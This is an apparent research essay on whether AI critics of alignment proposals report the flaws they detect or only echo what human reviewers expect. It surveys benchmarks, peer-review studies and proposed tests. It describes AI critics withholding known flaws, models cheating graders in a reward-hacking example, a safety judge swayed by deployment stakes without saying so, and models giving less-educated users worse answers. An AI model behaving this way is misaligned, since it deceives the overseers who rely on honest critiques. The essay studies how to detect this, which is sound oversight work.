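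They then put a similar claim into a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed, and asked for a single estimate. Opus questioned the statistic in its reasoning in only 15% of trials, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway (about 10% of all trials). Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic in 29% of trials and endorsed the source in about half of those.

In the other 85% of Opus's trials, the model may not have registered the problem. Probes trained on two open models could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the claim appeared alone, but in the group chat they did no better than chance. This matters for critics because a model can be able to detect a flaw without having detected it. Someone who asked the model about the interval afterwards would get the right answer and might wrongly conclude that it had already detected the flaw. The task also asked for an estimate,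 so the model did not violate its instructions by leaving out the flaw.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out errors that the model has detected. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning, and the models often reached the correct final answer without mentioning the mistake. The researchers take this as a sign that the models detected the mistakes, but the models might have simply worked out the answer again.

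### Different instructions, different reports

The clearest evidence that models leave out flaws they can report comes from changing the instructions while keeping the material the same. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) studied published rules for grading diabetic eye disease. Read literally, the rules have gaps. The English text, for example, gives no retinopathy grade to an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate, a fatty deposit on the retina. An experienced grader would choose a sensible grade without noticing the gap.

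Rovai and Rovai gave models 40 cases for which the rules provided no grade or more than one, and allowed them to answer "none" or "several". They told the models either to apply the text as written or to act as an experienced grader. The table shows how many of the 40 cases each model answered with a single grade, without reporting the defect in the rules.

| Model | Apply the text as written | Act as an experienced grader |
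|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without reasoning | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with reasoning | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with reasoning | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 6 | 13 |

Sonnet and Opus repaired about twice as many defects when they played the grader. They could evidently find those defects, but they mentioned fewer of them when prompted to behave like a human expert. This resembles human simulation, except that the models were instructed to do it. Also, a grader's job is to give a grade, so repairing a defect without mentioning it was reasonable. Because each answer came from a separate run, the experiment doesn't show that the models noticed the defects they repaired.

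*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when eight models acted as judges in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers inserted a false statement about the case's procedural history into one lawyer's argument and left the official record correct. The models repeated the false statement as fact in only 2.9% of rulings, but by default only 9% of rulings named the error and rejected it. When the prompt listed a judge's duties, that share rose to 25%. It rose from 53% to 84% for Claude Opus 5 and from 1% to 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while two other models didn't change.

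A model that avoided the error may not have noticed it, since it could have relied on the record or remembered the case from training. The list of duties may also have made the models check more carefully and detect more errors, rather than just report more of the errors they detected. Human annotators agreed only slightly on how the rulings had treated the false statement, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

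In another part of the study, models had to pass on evidence to a parliamentary committee. The researchers wrote two limitations, such as a small sample, into each of the witnesses' main claims. When the models cited a claim in their reports, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time by default and 33% of the time after a reminder of the role's duties. The witnesses had stated these limitations, so finding them took no special skill, and inability is a less likely explanation than it was for 3-SAT. But the models may have dropped the limitations because they were summarising, which always means leaving something out.

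The experiment by Xie and colleagues that comes closest to research review used 118 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Models decided whether to accept each paper, either from the paper alone or after reading four reviews of it. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against the conference's decision, and the fourth was specific and argued for it. The models disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time from the paper alone and 48% of the time with the reviews.

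Reviewers' opinions therefore led the models to some verdicts they would not have reached from the paper alone. The effect was 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Claude Opus 5, and the average effect disappeared when the prompt told the models to judge independently. However, these models could read the reviewers' opinions, whereas a human simulator has to predict them. The models may also have changed their minds sincerely, since taking other reviews into account is part of the job.

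A more pointed question can bring out a flaw that the first answer omitted, but it can also make the model report flaws that aren't there. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), prompts aimed at missing premises helped models find more of them but also caused more false alarms. Similarly, when Pradhan and Goley gave Opus a list of the exact statistical checks to make, it relied less on the impossible statistics but also less on valid ones.

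OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* changes the reward along with the question. The model gives its main answer, then writes a confession saying whether it did anything it shouldn't have. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward. In OpenAI's example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward in the main answer. Honesty still earns more in the confession as long as the grader can verify an honest admission more than half the time, which should be easy if the model shows how it cheated.

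Reviewers could similarly ask a critic, after it writes its critique, which flaws it noticed but left out. They could often check whether a flaw it named was real. It would be harder to check whether the critic had noticed the flaw while writing the critique, because it might have found the flaw only when the question made it read the proposal again.

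## How do current models do when experts grade criticism of AI safety arguments?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a dataset that is closer to alignment proposals than summaries or court cases are. Some of its arguments concern AI safety, and experts have graded criticisms of them by hand. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the benchmark built on this dataset, tests how well a model tells good criticism from bad. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings.

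The dataset also covers decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. In an early version, AI safety and decision theory made up a small minority of the items, though the team planned to add more. In all these topics, nobody can look up the right answer and there is no agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments.

### How the experts rate a critique

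*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that experts can judge an argument more reliably than the conclusion it supports. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite welfare is irrelevant to someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. For a reader who fully believed the position, a critique with centrality c and strength s should lower their confidence from 1 to

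1 − c × s.

A critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends lowers the position to 0.75. The other dimensions are correctness, clarity, dead weight (irrelevant content), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and an overall score. Raters start the overall score at c × s, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. Another critique points out that the moral claim enters through the second premise, and the experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus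 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy. A human simulator would add this kind of flaw to a critique, a familiar objection that doesn't apply, but Opus 4 may simply have misunderstood the argument.

Some of the rating rules discourage empty criticism. A complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" normally scores zero unless it names a specific flaw, and an appeal to what most philosophers think adds nothing to a critique's strength. However, a critique can earn full marks for an objection the raters had already thought of, as long as the flaw is real.

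To measure how much experts agree, four to six people independently rated critiques from a set of 52, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. On a measure that combines the differences across dimensions, raters' first ratings were on average 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on its conclusion.

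Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in housing, which objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts gave this critique overall scores ranging from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who supported the proposal would already have taken the objection into account.

### What the score measures

Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, defines the LMCA score as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings, x, and the experts' average overall ratings, y:

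r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

A model can rate every critique 0.2 too high without lowering its score, because the correlation depends only on how its ratings rise and fall with the experts'. Random ratings score about 0, and a perfect copy of the experts' ratings scores 100. Based on how much the experts disagree with each other, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score only about 85.

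LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes equally from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and a test of reasoning about decision theory. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6, with a 95% margin of 2.1 points. The estimated ceiling is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Opus 5's index score implies that it scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it could have scored no more than 100 on each of the other two tests. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

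The 2025 results used a different measure, based on which of two critiques of the same position a model preferred. If experts scored the critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model had an error of 0.7 if it preferred the worse one and zero if it preferred the better one. The table gives the average error for some of the models, and lower is better.

| Model | Average ranking error, 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
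| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Newer and larger models generally did better, although Cooper and colleagues had worried that training models to please users, or to be safe, might make them worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

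These scores may partly reflect who wrote each critique. Model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, while long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the writing style.

### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's judgement with the LMCA ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. They took the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

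rating = Σ d × p(d).

This method gives the same answer every time and needs no examples of expert reasoning, which take people much longer to produce than ratings. During training, the model earned the most credit for probability on the expert's rating and some for probability on nearby digits. If the researchers had scored only the average, the model could have expressed a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

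The judge was trained on five different splits of the data, and each time it improved on critiques it hadn't seen. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a small comparison before training, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 with written reasoning and 0.065 without, so reasoning may now help more than it did in 2025.

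Most of the gain came from recognising weak critiques. In one test set, experts gave 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones a score of 0.1 or less. The original Qwen model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high.

A developer who had used the original model to reward a critic would therefore have encouraged fluent but worthless objections. The trained judge removes much of that reward. It may have learned to give lower scores to the confident style of model-written text. Another possible explanation is that the team had used other models to choose which model-written critiques to include in the dataset, which favoured weak critiques that models tend to overrate.

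To test whether the judge relied on style, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five splits, possibly because training stopped too early. On one split, training for twelve passes through the data instead of three lowered the error from 0.076 to 0.053 on English critiques and from 0.084 to 0.055 on Mandarin ones. Before training, the errors were 0.111 and 0.098.

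These checks make it unlikely that the judge had merely memorised the wording of critiques. But rewording a critique keeps its objection, so the checks can't show whether the judge recognises sound objections or has learned which ones these experts tend to like. The researchers conclude that models can judge such arguments better than ordinary prompting brings out. That is plausible, because a few hundred examples are unlikely to have taught Qwen much philosophy, but Qwen could equally have been drawing on an ability to predict philosophers' judgements.

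They hope to use such judges to train models to reason better, and they expect the models to exploit the judges' weaknesses. The reward would still be predicted approval, as in RLHF.

### Criticisms that models write themselves

A model can recognise a strong objection that it couldn't have thought of itself. Cooper and colleagues describe a way to test how well models write objections too. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing arguments. The index doesn't yet include this test.

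The most detailed evidence on the quality of model-written criticism comes from ordinary science. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the papers' code and supplementary files and search the web. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those rated above 0 had sufficient evidence.

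| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Sufficient evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

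The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers in the last column was statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. This limit may have raised the models' averages by letting them keep only their best points, but it also sometimes forced them to leave out flaws. Newer models have since replaced all three.

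The scientists' judgements were uncertain. When two of them judged the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 85.8% of the time, but most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. They agreed on how significant the criticism was 59.9% of the time.

About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for matched criticisms, though they less often rated the unmatched ones highly significant. So the models did more than repeat what a paper's reviewers would have written. But a flaw also counts as expected if reviewers would readily accept it, and the scientists accepted most of the unmatched criticisms. If a model had found a real flaw that the scientists couldn't recognise, they would probably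 have marked it incorrect.

Pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers, so adding a second AI critic may do little to reveal what the first one left out. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper that 83.0% of the human criticisms addressed, but they made the same criticism as the human reviewer in only 46.3% of cases.

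The models made most of their incorrect criticisms because they didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers, or exaggerated minor problems. The first two are failures of ability. Exaggeration could come from training that rewards critics for sounding severe, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### AI reports at an alignment journal

The forthcoming Alignment journal plans to give reviewers an AI report on each paper only after they have submitted their own first report, so that the AI's opinion doesn't anchor theirs. This would also leave a record of which flaws reviewers found unaided, so the journal could see how often the AI report contained something new to them.

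The journal also plans to use AI to check papers for serious problems before sending them to reviewers. At first it would show any it finds to an editor, and it might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically. It is focusing on mistakes that an expert can check efficiently, where a critic has least to gain from guessing what reviewers expect. Authors, reviewers and editors could all use AI, but reviewers would have to disclose it.

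Among earlier trials, the Alignment journal describes a much larger one at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of its 22,977 submissions an AI review without a score. In a survey afterward, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed things that people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

### When expert opinion is the answer key

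LMCA and the study by Kim and colleagues both count a criticism as good if experts think it is, so a perfect simulator of those experts would get full marks, as it would on TASTE.

Suppose experts rate five critiques 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, but the last one is right. A judge that correctly rates it 0.9 and agrees with the experts on the other four would have an LMCA score of 36, while a judge that simulated the experts would score 100. Among 1,461 arguments, one such case would hardly affect the score, so if experts rarely reject good objections, the two judges will have almost the same score.

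Two of the rating rules make such cases more likely for objections that reviewers don't expect. If a critique depends on a factual claim that is hard to verify, Cooper and colleagues let raters judge the claim by how likely it seems to them. An expert who was told that a probe might be detecting missing full stops, but couldn't inspect the data, would be rating how plausible that sounded. A critique can also get an overall score of zero if raters can't make sense of it. This is reasonable for muddled writing, but it would also penalise a correct objection that relied on concepts people don't have.

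Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model could score well above the estimated ceiling of 85 if it learned Cooper's particular leanings as well as what makes a critique good. If the estimate is right, scores above 85 would be a sign that the model is simulating Cooper.

A high score on unseen arguments still shows that a model can identify the objections experts accept after careful thought, and can usually distinguish them from polished but empty ones. If the model omits an objection from its own critique but rates it highly when someone else raises it, it can evidently recognise that the objection is important, but may not have come up with it.

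Simulating strong experts would also help many reviewers. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to rate even a short critique, and at five minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take nearly 180 hours. Few reviewers of alignment proposals have that much time, or even seven hours to discuss 52 critiques with colleagues. A critic that predicted what such a group would conclude after discussion could warn a hurried reviewer about the mistake that Opus 4 made with Aunt Dahlia. To find out whether the critic also reports flaws that the whole group would miss, developers need tests whose answers don't depend on the group's opinion. For example, they could plant flaws without the group's knowledge.

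## What tests of a critic's behaviour could reveal the failure?

A critique on its own can't show what the critic left out, so a tester needs something to compare it with, such as a planted flaw or a second critique written for different readers. The table lists five such tests. None of the experiments described below used alignment proposals, so the last column gives the closest test researchers have tried.

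| Test | Direct translator | Human simulator | What else could look like human simulation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw that reviewers miss | Reports the flaw if it detects it | Omits the flaw even if it detects it | The critic didn't detect the flaw, or gave others priority | Run on ordinary research papers |
| Change the stated readers | Reports the same flaws in different words | Reports different flaws | The critic leaves out what readers know or can't follow, or works harder for experts | Run on health advice; only a proposal for critiques |
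| Compare the critique with a forecast | Gives the reasons for a low forecast | Praises work that it expects to fail | The forecast rests on an average failure rate or a vague impression | Proposal; researchers have tested forecasts alone |
| Use papers refuted after training | Reports the flaw if it detects it | Repeats the reviewers' good opinion | The paper didn't contain enough evidence to find the flaw | Run in a related form, on retracted papers |
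| Search for a revealing alteration | Names the flaw before the search begins | Contradicts itself, or gives a verdict that an experiment disproves | The critic first notices the flaw in the altered version | Proposal, with one small trial on writing style |

### Planting flaws that reviewers miss

Almost any real flaw is useful when developers plant flaws to train a critic, but a test for human simulation needs flaws that typical reviewers overlook, because a human simulator would also report the ones they notice. The tester could show each altered proposal to several reviewers and keep only the flaws that most of them missed. In the probe proposal, most reviewers would probably miss the deletion of full stops from the false statements but notice a sample cut to fifty statements.

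Existing benchmarks mostly measure whether AI systems can find planted errors. Litvak replaced an initial set of errors that the models found too easily, and made the new ones harder partly by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. So most of the errors that one system failed to report were caught by another, but this doesn't show that the first system had detected them.

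Scores are lower on other benchmarks. For *FLAWS* (2025), researchers used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 pairs of papers and errors. GPT-5 did best, identifying 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten candidate passages. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the reasoning in nearly 150 full papers, and automatic reviewers did badly on those too. Given these results, a critic that omits a flaw most likely couldn't find it, so a tester needs separate evidence that the critic detected the flaw.

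One reviewing system's notes show that it sometimes recorded a problem and then left it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to read a paper section by section, record claims and doubts in a log, and write its review from the log. On 115 papers with planted errors, its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative. In a sample of the errors its reviews missed, the model had logged 44% of those in papers' conclusions. In one case, it had noted that the conclusion overstated the results, yet its review listed only missing baselines and limited ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time).

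The omission looks a lot like human simulation, because machine learning reviewers make those complaints all the time and training had partly rewarded the model for giving papers scores close to the human average. But reviewers also often complain about overstated conclusions, so a human simulator would have had little reason to omit that complaint. Fang and colleagues think the system prioritized other weaknesses and could improve by selecting better from its log.

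A better test would compare flaws that reviewers catch with flaws that they miss. In a made-up example, a critic can identify all 80 planted flaws when asked about the relevant part of the proposal, while reviewers usually catch 40 and miss the other 40. If the critic's ordinary critiques mention 32 of the flaws that reviewers catch and only 12 of those they miss, the critic is following the reviewers' pattern. But the flaws that reviewers miss may just be harder for any reader to notice. To check, the tester could give the critic more time to analyse each proposal. A critic that overlooks these flaws should find more of them, while a human simulator could use the time to predict the reviewers more accurately.

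The tester should also run the critic on the original proposals, because a critic that comments on nearly everything will sometimes mention a planted flaw by luck. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct. If the critic makes the same objection to the original proposal, the objection is not evidence that it noticed the alteration.

### Telling the critic who its readers are

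A tester could instead keep the proposal fixed and change only the sentence in the instructions that says whether the readers are new students, specialists, or another AI that will revise the proposal. A direct translator would report the same flaws to each audience but explain them differently. A human simulator's list of flaws would change, because specialists expect flaws that students don't.

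The closest experiment so far concerned medical advice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, each time adding a short description of one of twelve users, who ranged from a 16-year-old student to a retired pharmacist. To separate content from wording, they counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained, such as withdrawal symptoms, nicotine replacement and prescription drugs.

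The content of the answers varied considerably with the user. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to users who presented themselves as experts than to novices. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave experts an average of 2.74 facts and novices 4.17.

A model that simulated experts would be more likely to include extra facts than to leave them out. The models may have assumed that experts already knew the basics, which is the main innocent explanation for any difference between audiences. The answers given to teenagers have another innocent explanation, which is that US regulators haven't approved these drugs for minors. When Yousefi and colleagues told the models to give everyone the same core facts, the difference between age groups in naming the drugs shrank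 in all six models. The difference between experts and novices shrank in only three of the five models that had shown it. A test of critics could similarly instruct them to report every flaw that would change the conclusion, whoever the readers are.

A change in a critic's answer is harder to excuse as tailoring to the user when the new answer is wrong. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that three older models were less accurate when the prompt described the user as less educated.

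A model may also give no sign that the extra sentence affected it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether responses were safe, and varied a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. On one set of subtly harmful responses, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% unsafe without the sentence, but only 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of these consequences. The sentence described the stakes of the judgement rather than who would read it, but the result suggests that reading a critic's reasoning would be a poor substitute for comparing its critiques.

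To rule out tailoring, the tester can choose flaws that students would overlook but could easily understand, such as the missing full stops. A critic that predicts what students would conclude has a reason to omit these flaws, while one that leaves out difficult material for students' sake does not. The test is weaker for a critic that learned from ratings, because students might accept the criticism once they had read it. Such a critic could report the missing full stops and still leave out flaws that students would doubt.

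Critics may also analyse a proposal more carefully when they write for specialists. The tester could have the critic write one set of notes and then use them to write both the specialists' critique and the students' critique. If a flaw in the notes appears only in the specialists' critique, a lack of analysis can't explain why the students' critique omits it.

A critic that gives the same critique whatever the prompt says about its readers may still be simulating humans, because it might always simulate the reviewers who rated it in training. Naming an AI as the reader is useful because there is then no human audience to predict, but the critic could still simulate those reviewers or try to predict the AI's opinion. If it reports more flaws to an AI, that may only be because an AI can read a longer list.

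### How many proposals would the audience test need?

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester plants one flaw in each of 60 proposals, choosing flaws that students usually overlook but can easily understand. The critic reviews every proposal twice, in separate conversations, and is told once that the audience is students and once that it is specialists. Someone who doesn't know the stated audience then records whether each critique names the planted flaw.

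| Which critiques name the planted flaw | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 24 |
| Only the one for specialists | 9 | 15 |
| Only the one for students | 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 12 | 18 |

Each critic names the flaw in 39 of its 60 critiques for specialists (65%). In the critiques for students, the direct translator again names it in 39, but the human simulator names it in only 27 (45%). The direct translator's result still differs between the two readers on 18 proposals, because a model rarely writes the same critique twice, but those differences are split evenly, 9 in each direction. The human simulator's result also differs on 18 proposals, but it names the flaw only for specialists on 15 of them and only for students on 3. If the stated reader made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

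This comparison is called McNemar's test, and Gupta and colleagues used it for their paired verdicts. The number of proposals it needs is approximately

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²,

where s is the share of proposals on which the result changes and d is the difference between the two rates. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here s is 0.30 and d is 0.20, so the tester needs 57 proposals. If the real difference were 10 percentage points and s stayed the same, the tester would need about 230, and a difference of 5 points would take about 940. TASTE, with its 92 pairs of proposals, would be large enough to reveal the 20-point difference but would probably miss the 5-point one.

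Repeating each critique several times would reduce random variation, so the tester could use fewer proposals. Yousefi and colleagues asked each question five times for this reason and averaged the answers.

### Comparing the critique with a forecast

The tester could ask the critic, in a separate conversation, how likely a result is to replicate. Suppose the critic gives the probe a 15% chance of working on a new set of statements, but in its critique it calls the evidence solid and asks only for a larger sample. This would resemble the sign of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues describe, in which a model denies a fact but predicts its consequences. A direct translator would explain its doubt, or say that it had a doubt it couldn't explain.

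A critic can give a low forecast without having found a flaw. The Center for Open Science ran a competition to predict which findings, mostly from the social and behavioural sciences, would replicate, and only about half did. A critic that knew this could give every paper a 50% chance without reading any. A forecast is more informative when it is much lower than the critic's forecasts for similar papers. Even then, it may reflect a vague impression, as in the discriminator-critique gap, or the critic's prediction of what experts would bet.

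The competition also shows how unreliable such forecasts can be. COS used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round. According to COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, all 15 teams beat it in the second round, but their forecasts for findings that failed to replicate were still too high. COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 on the final set of 41 claims. Of the claims with the highest forecasts, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest.

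Forecasts of machine learning experiments are closer to what a critic of alignment proposals would need. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how changes to a program would affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Its results ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across the eight tasks. All five models underestimated large changes, so a critic that predicts a moderate loss of accuracy may have found evidence of a severe one.

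Opus also did better with more reasoning. Its R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. A tester should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning for the forecast and the critique. Otherwise, the forecast might reflect a flaw that the critic had no time to find when writing the critique.

With enough papers, the tester could run the experiments and check whether the critic forecasts the results more accurately than people who have read its critiques. If the critic did much better, its critiques would be leaving out useful information, though the critic might be unable to put that information into words. Neither COS nor Bansal and colleagues made this comparison.

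### Papers that later turned out to be wrong

Test cases could also come from real papers whose flaws came to light after the critic's training data ended. The critic can't have read about these flaws, and the reviewers at the time evidently didn't consider them serious enough to reject the papers. A human simulator should therefore judge the papers as favourably as those reviewers did. Dycke and Gurevych mention two earlier projects that tested automatic reviewers on retracted papers, using errors the papers' own authors had reported.

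But people often discover a flaw by collecting new data or running a new experiment, and the original paper may contain no hint of the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester collects 100 refuted papers and only 30 contain evidence of the flaw. A very capable human simulator detects the flaw in 20 of them but reports it in 5. A less capable direct translator detects the flaw in 5 and reports all 5. Both score 5%, although only the simulator is withholding anything. The score depends on both how well a critic can anticipate later discoveries and how honestly it reports what it has detected.

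Skill at solving scientific problems doesn't guarantee that kind of foresight. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o, a much older model than today's critics, on questions about later advances in AI. Given the same evidence, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5%.

A high score would also be hard to interpret. A critic that condemned every paper would catch every refuted one, so the tester should include papers of the same age that have held up. The critic might also have seen the refutations in its training data, which is harder to rule out if the developer is vague about when that data ends.

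The test is more informative about honesty if the tester uses only flaws that someone could have found in the original text or code, and separately confirms that the critic can detect them. It then works much like a test with planted flaws, with errors that are more realistic, but the tester can't choose them or include flaws that people haven't found yet.

### Pfau's search for a revealing alteration

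The other tests depend on the tester knowing about a flaw or waiting for an experiment to expose one. Pfau's counterfactual search tries to find an altered version of the paper that would make an unknown flaw visible. In his example of the transformer paper, it would work as follows:

1. The critic reads the paper, x, and gives a verdict, y, that the paper is trustworthy.
2. The tester sets the opposite verdict, y′, as the target, and a language model writes many altered versions of the paper.
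3. The tester scores each altered version, x′, and selects the best.
4. The critic gives its verdict on the selected version.
5. An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model that people trust, compares the papers and the verdicts and runs the code if necessary.

The score for each version is

log P(y′ | x′) + log P(x′ | x) − log P(x′).

The search favours versions of the paper that reverse the critic's verdict and are easy to predict from the original but hard to predict without it. Pfau would measure this predictability using probabilities from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to keep the search focused on the original paper.

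The following scores are invented and apply to a short extract from the paper and its code.

| Version | Log probability of the opposite verdict | Log probability given the original | Log probability without the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | −6 | −2 | −300 | 292 |
| Better positional encoding | −0.1 | −12 | −302 | 289.9 |
| Unrelated bad paper | −0.1 | −280 | −280 | −0.1 |

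The unrelated paper scores badly because reading the original doesn't help to predict it. But the unchanged copy beats the version with the better encoding, because an exact copy is the easiest text to predict from the original. The search therefore needs another rule that Pfau suggests, which is to consider only versions that change the verdict. The version with the better encoding then wins.

The altered paper still claims that the transformer can't do the planning task, but its code now shows the transformer learning the task. The critic must then either contradict its first verdict or give one that the code disproves.

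This would expose the flaw in the paper, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the critic was dishonest. An honest critic that had never considered the encoding might also trust the original and then change its verdict after seeing the new version. The search could also choose a meaningless edit that happens to confuse the model. Or it might change the encoding along with several other features of newer transformers, because those improvements usually appear together. The overseer would then have trouble telling which change mattered, although comparing many altered versions might help.

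Pfau tested the scoring on authorship in a small experiment. He took a passage by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, and had GPT-4 write 25 versions in the style of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the subject. The target verdict was that Yudkowsky had written the passage, and a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, supplied the probabilities used in the scoring. Pfau compared the version rated most likely to be Yudkowsky's with one that also scored well on closeness to the original, hoping to find out what the model had learned about Yudkowsky's style.

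Pfau learned some concrete features of the style, but he called the interpretation highly subjective. The experiment also left out the hardest part of the search, because Pfau's prompt told GPT-4 what kind of change to make. A search on the transformer paper would have to discover that the encoding mattered.

The scoring rule also has trouble with fixes that people would be very unlikely to write, which was a commenter's main objection. If an unusual word is equally improbable with and without the original paper, the second and third terms cancel, so the word isn't penalized. This helps unusual fixes but, as the commenter pointed out, it also helps gibberish. In the experiment, Pfau gave the third term only a small weight, which keeps the text readable but restores most of the penalty on unusual fixes.

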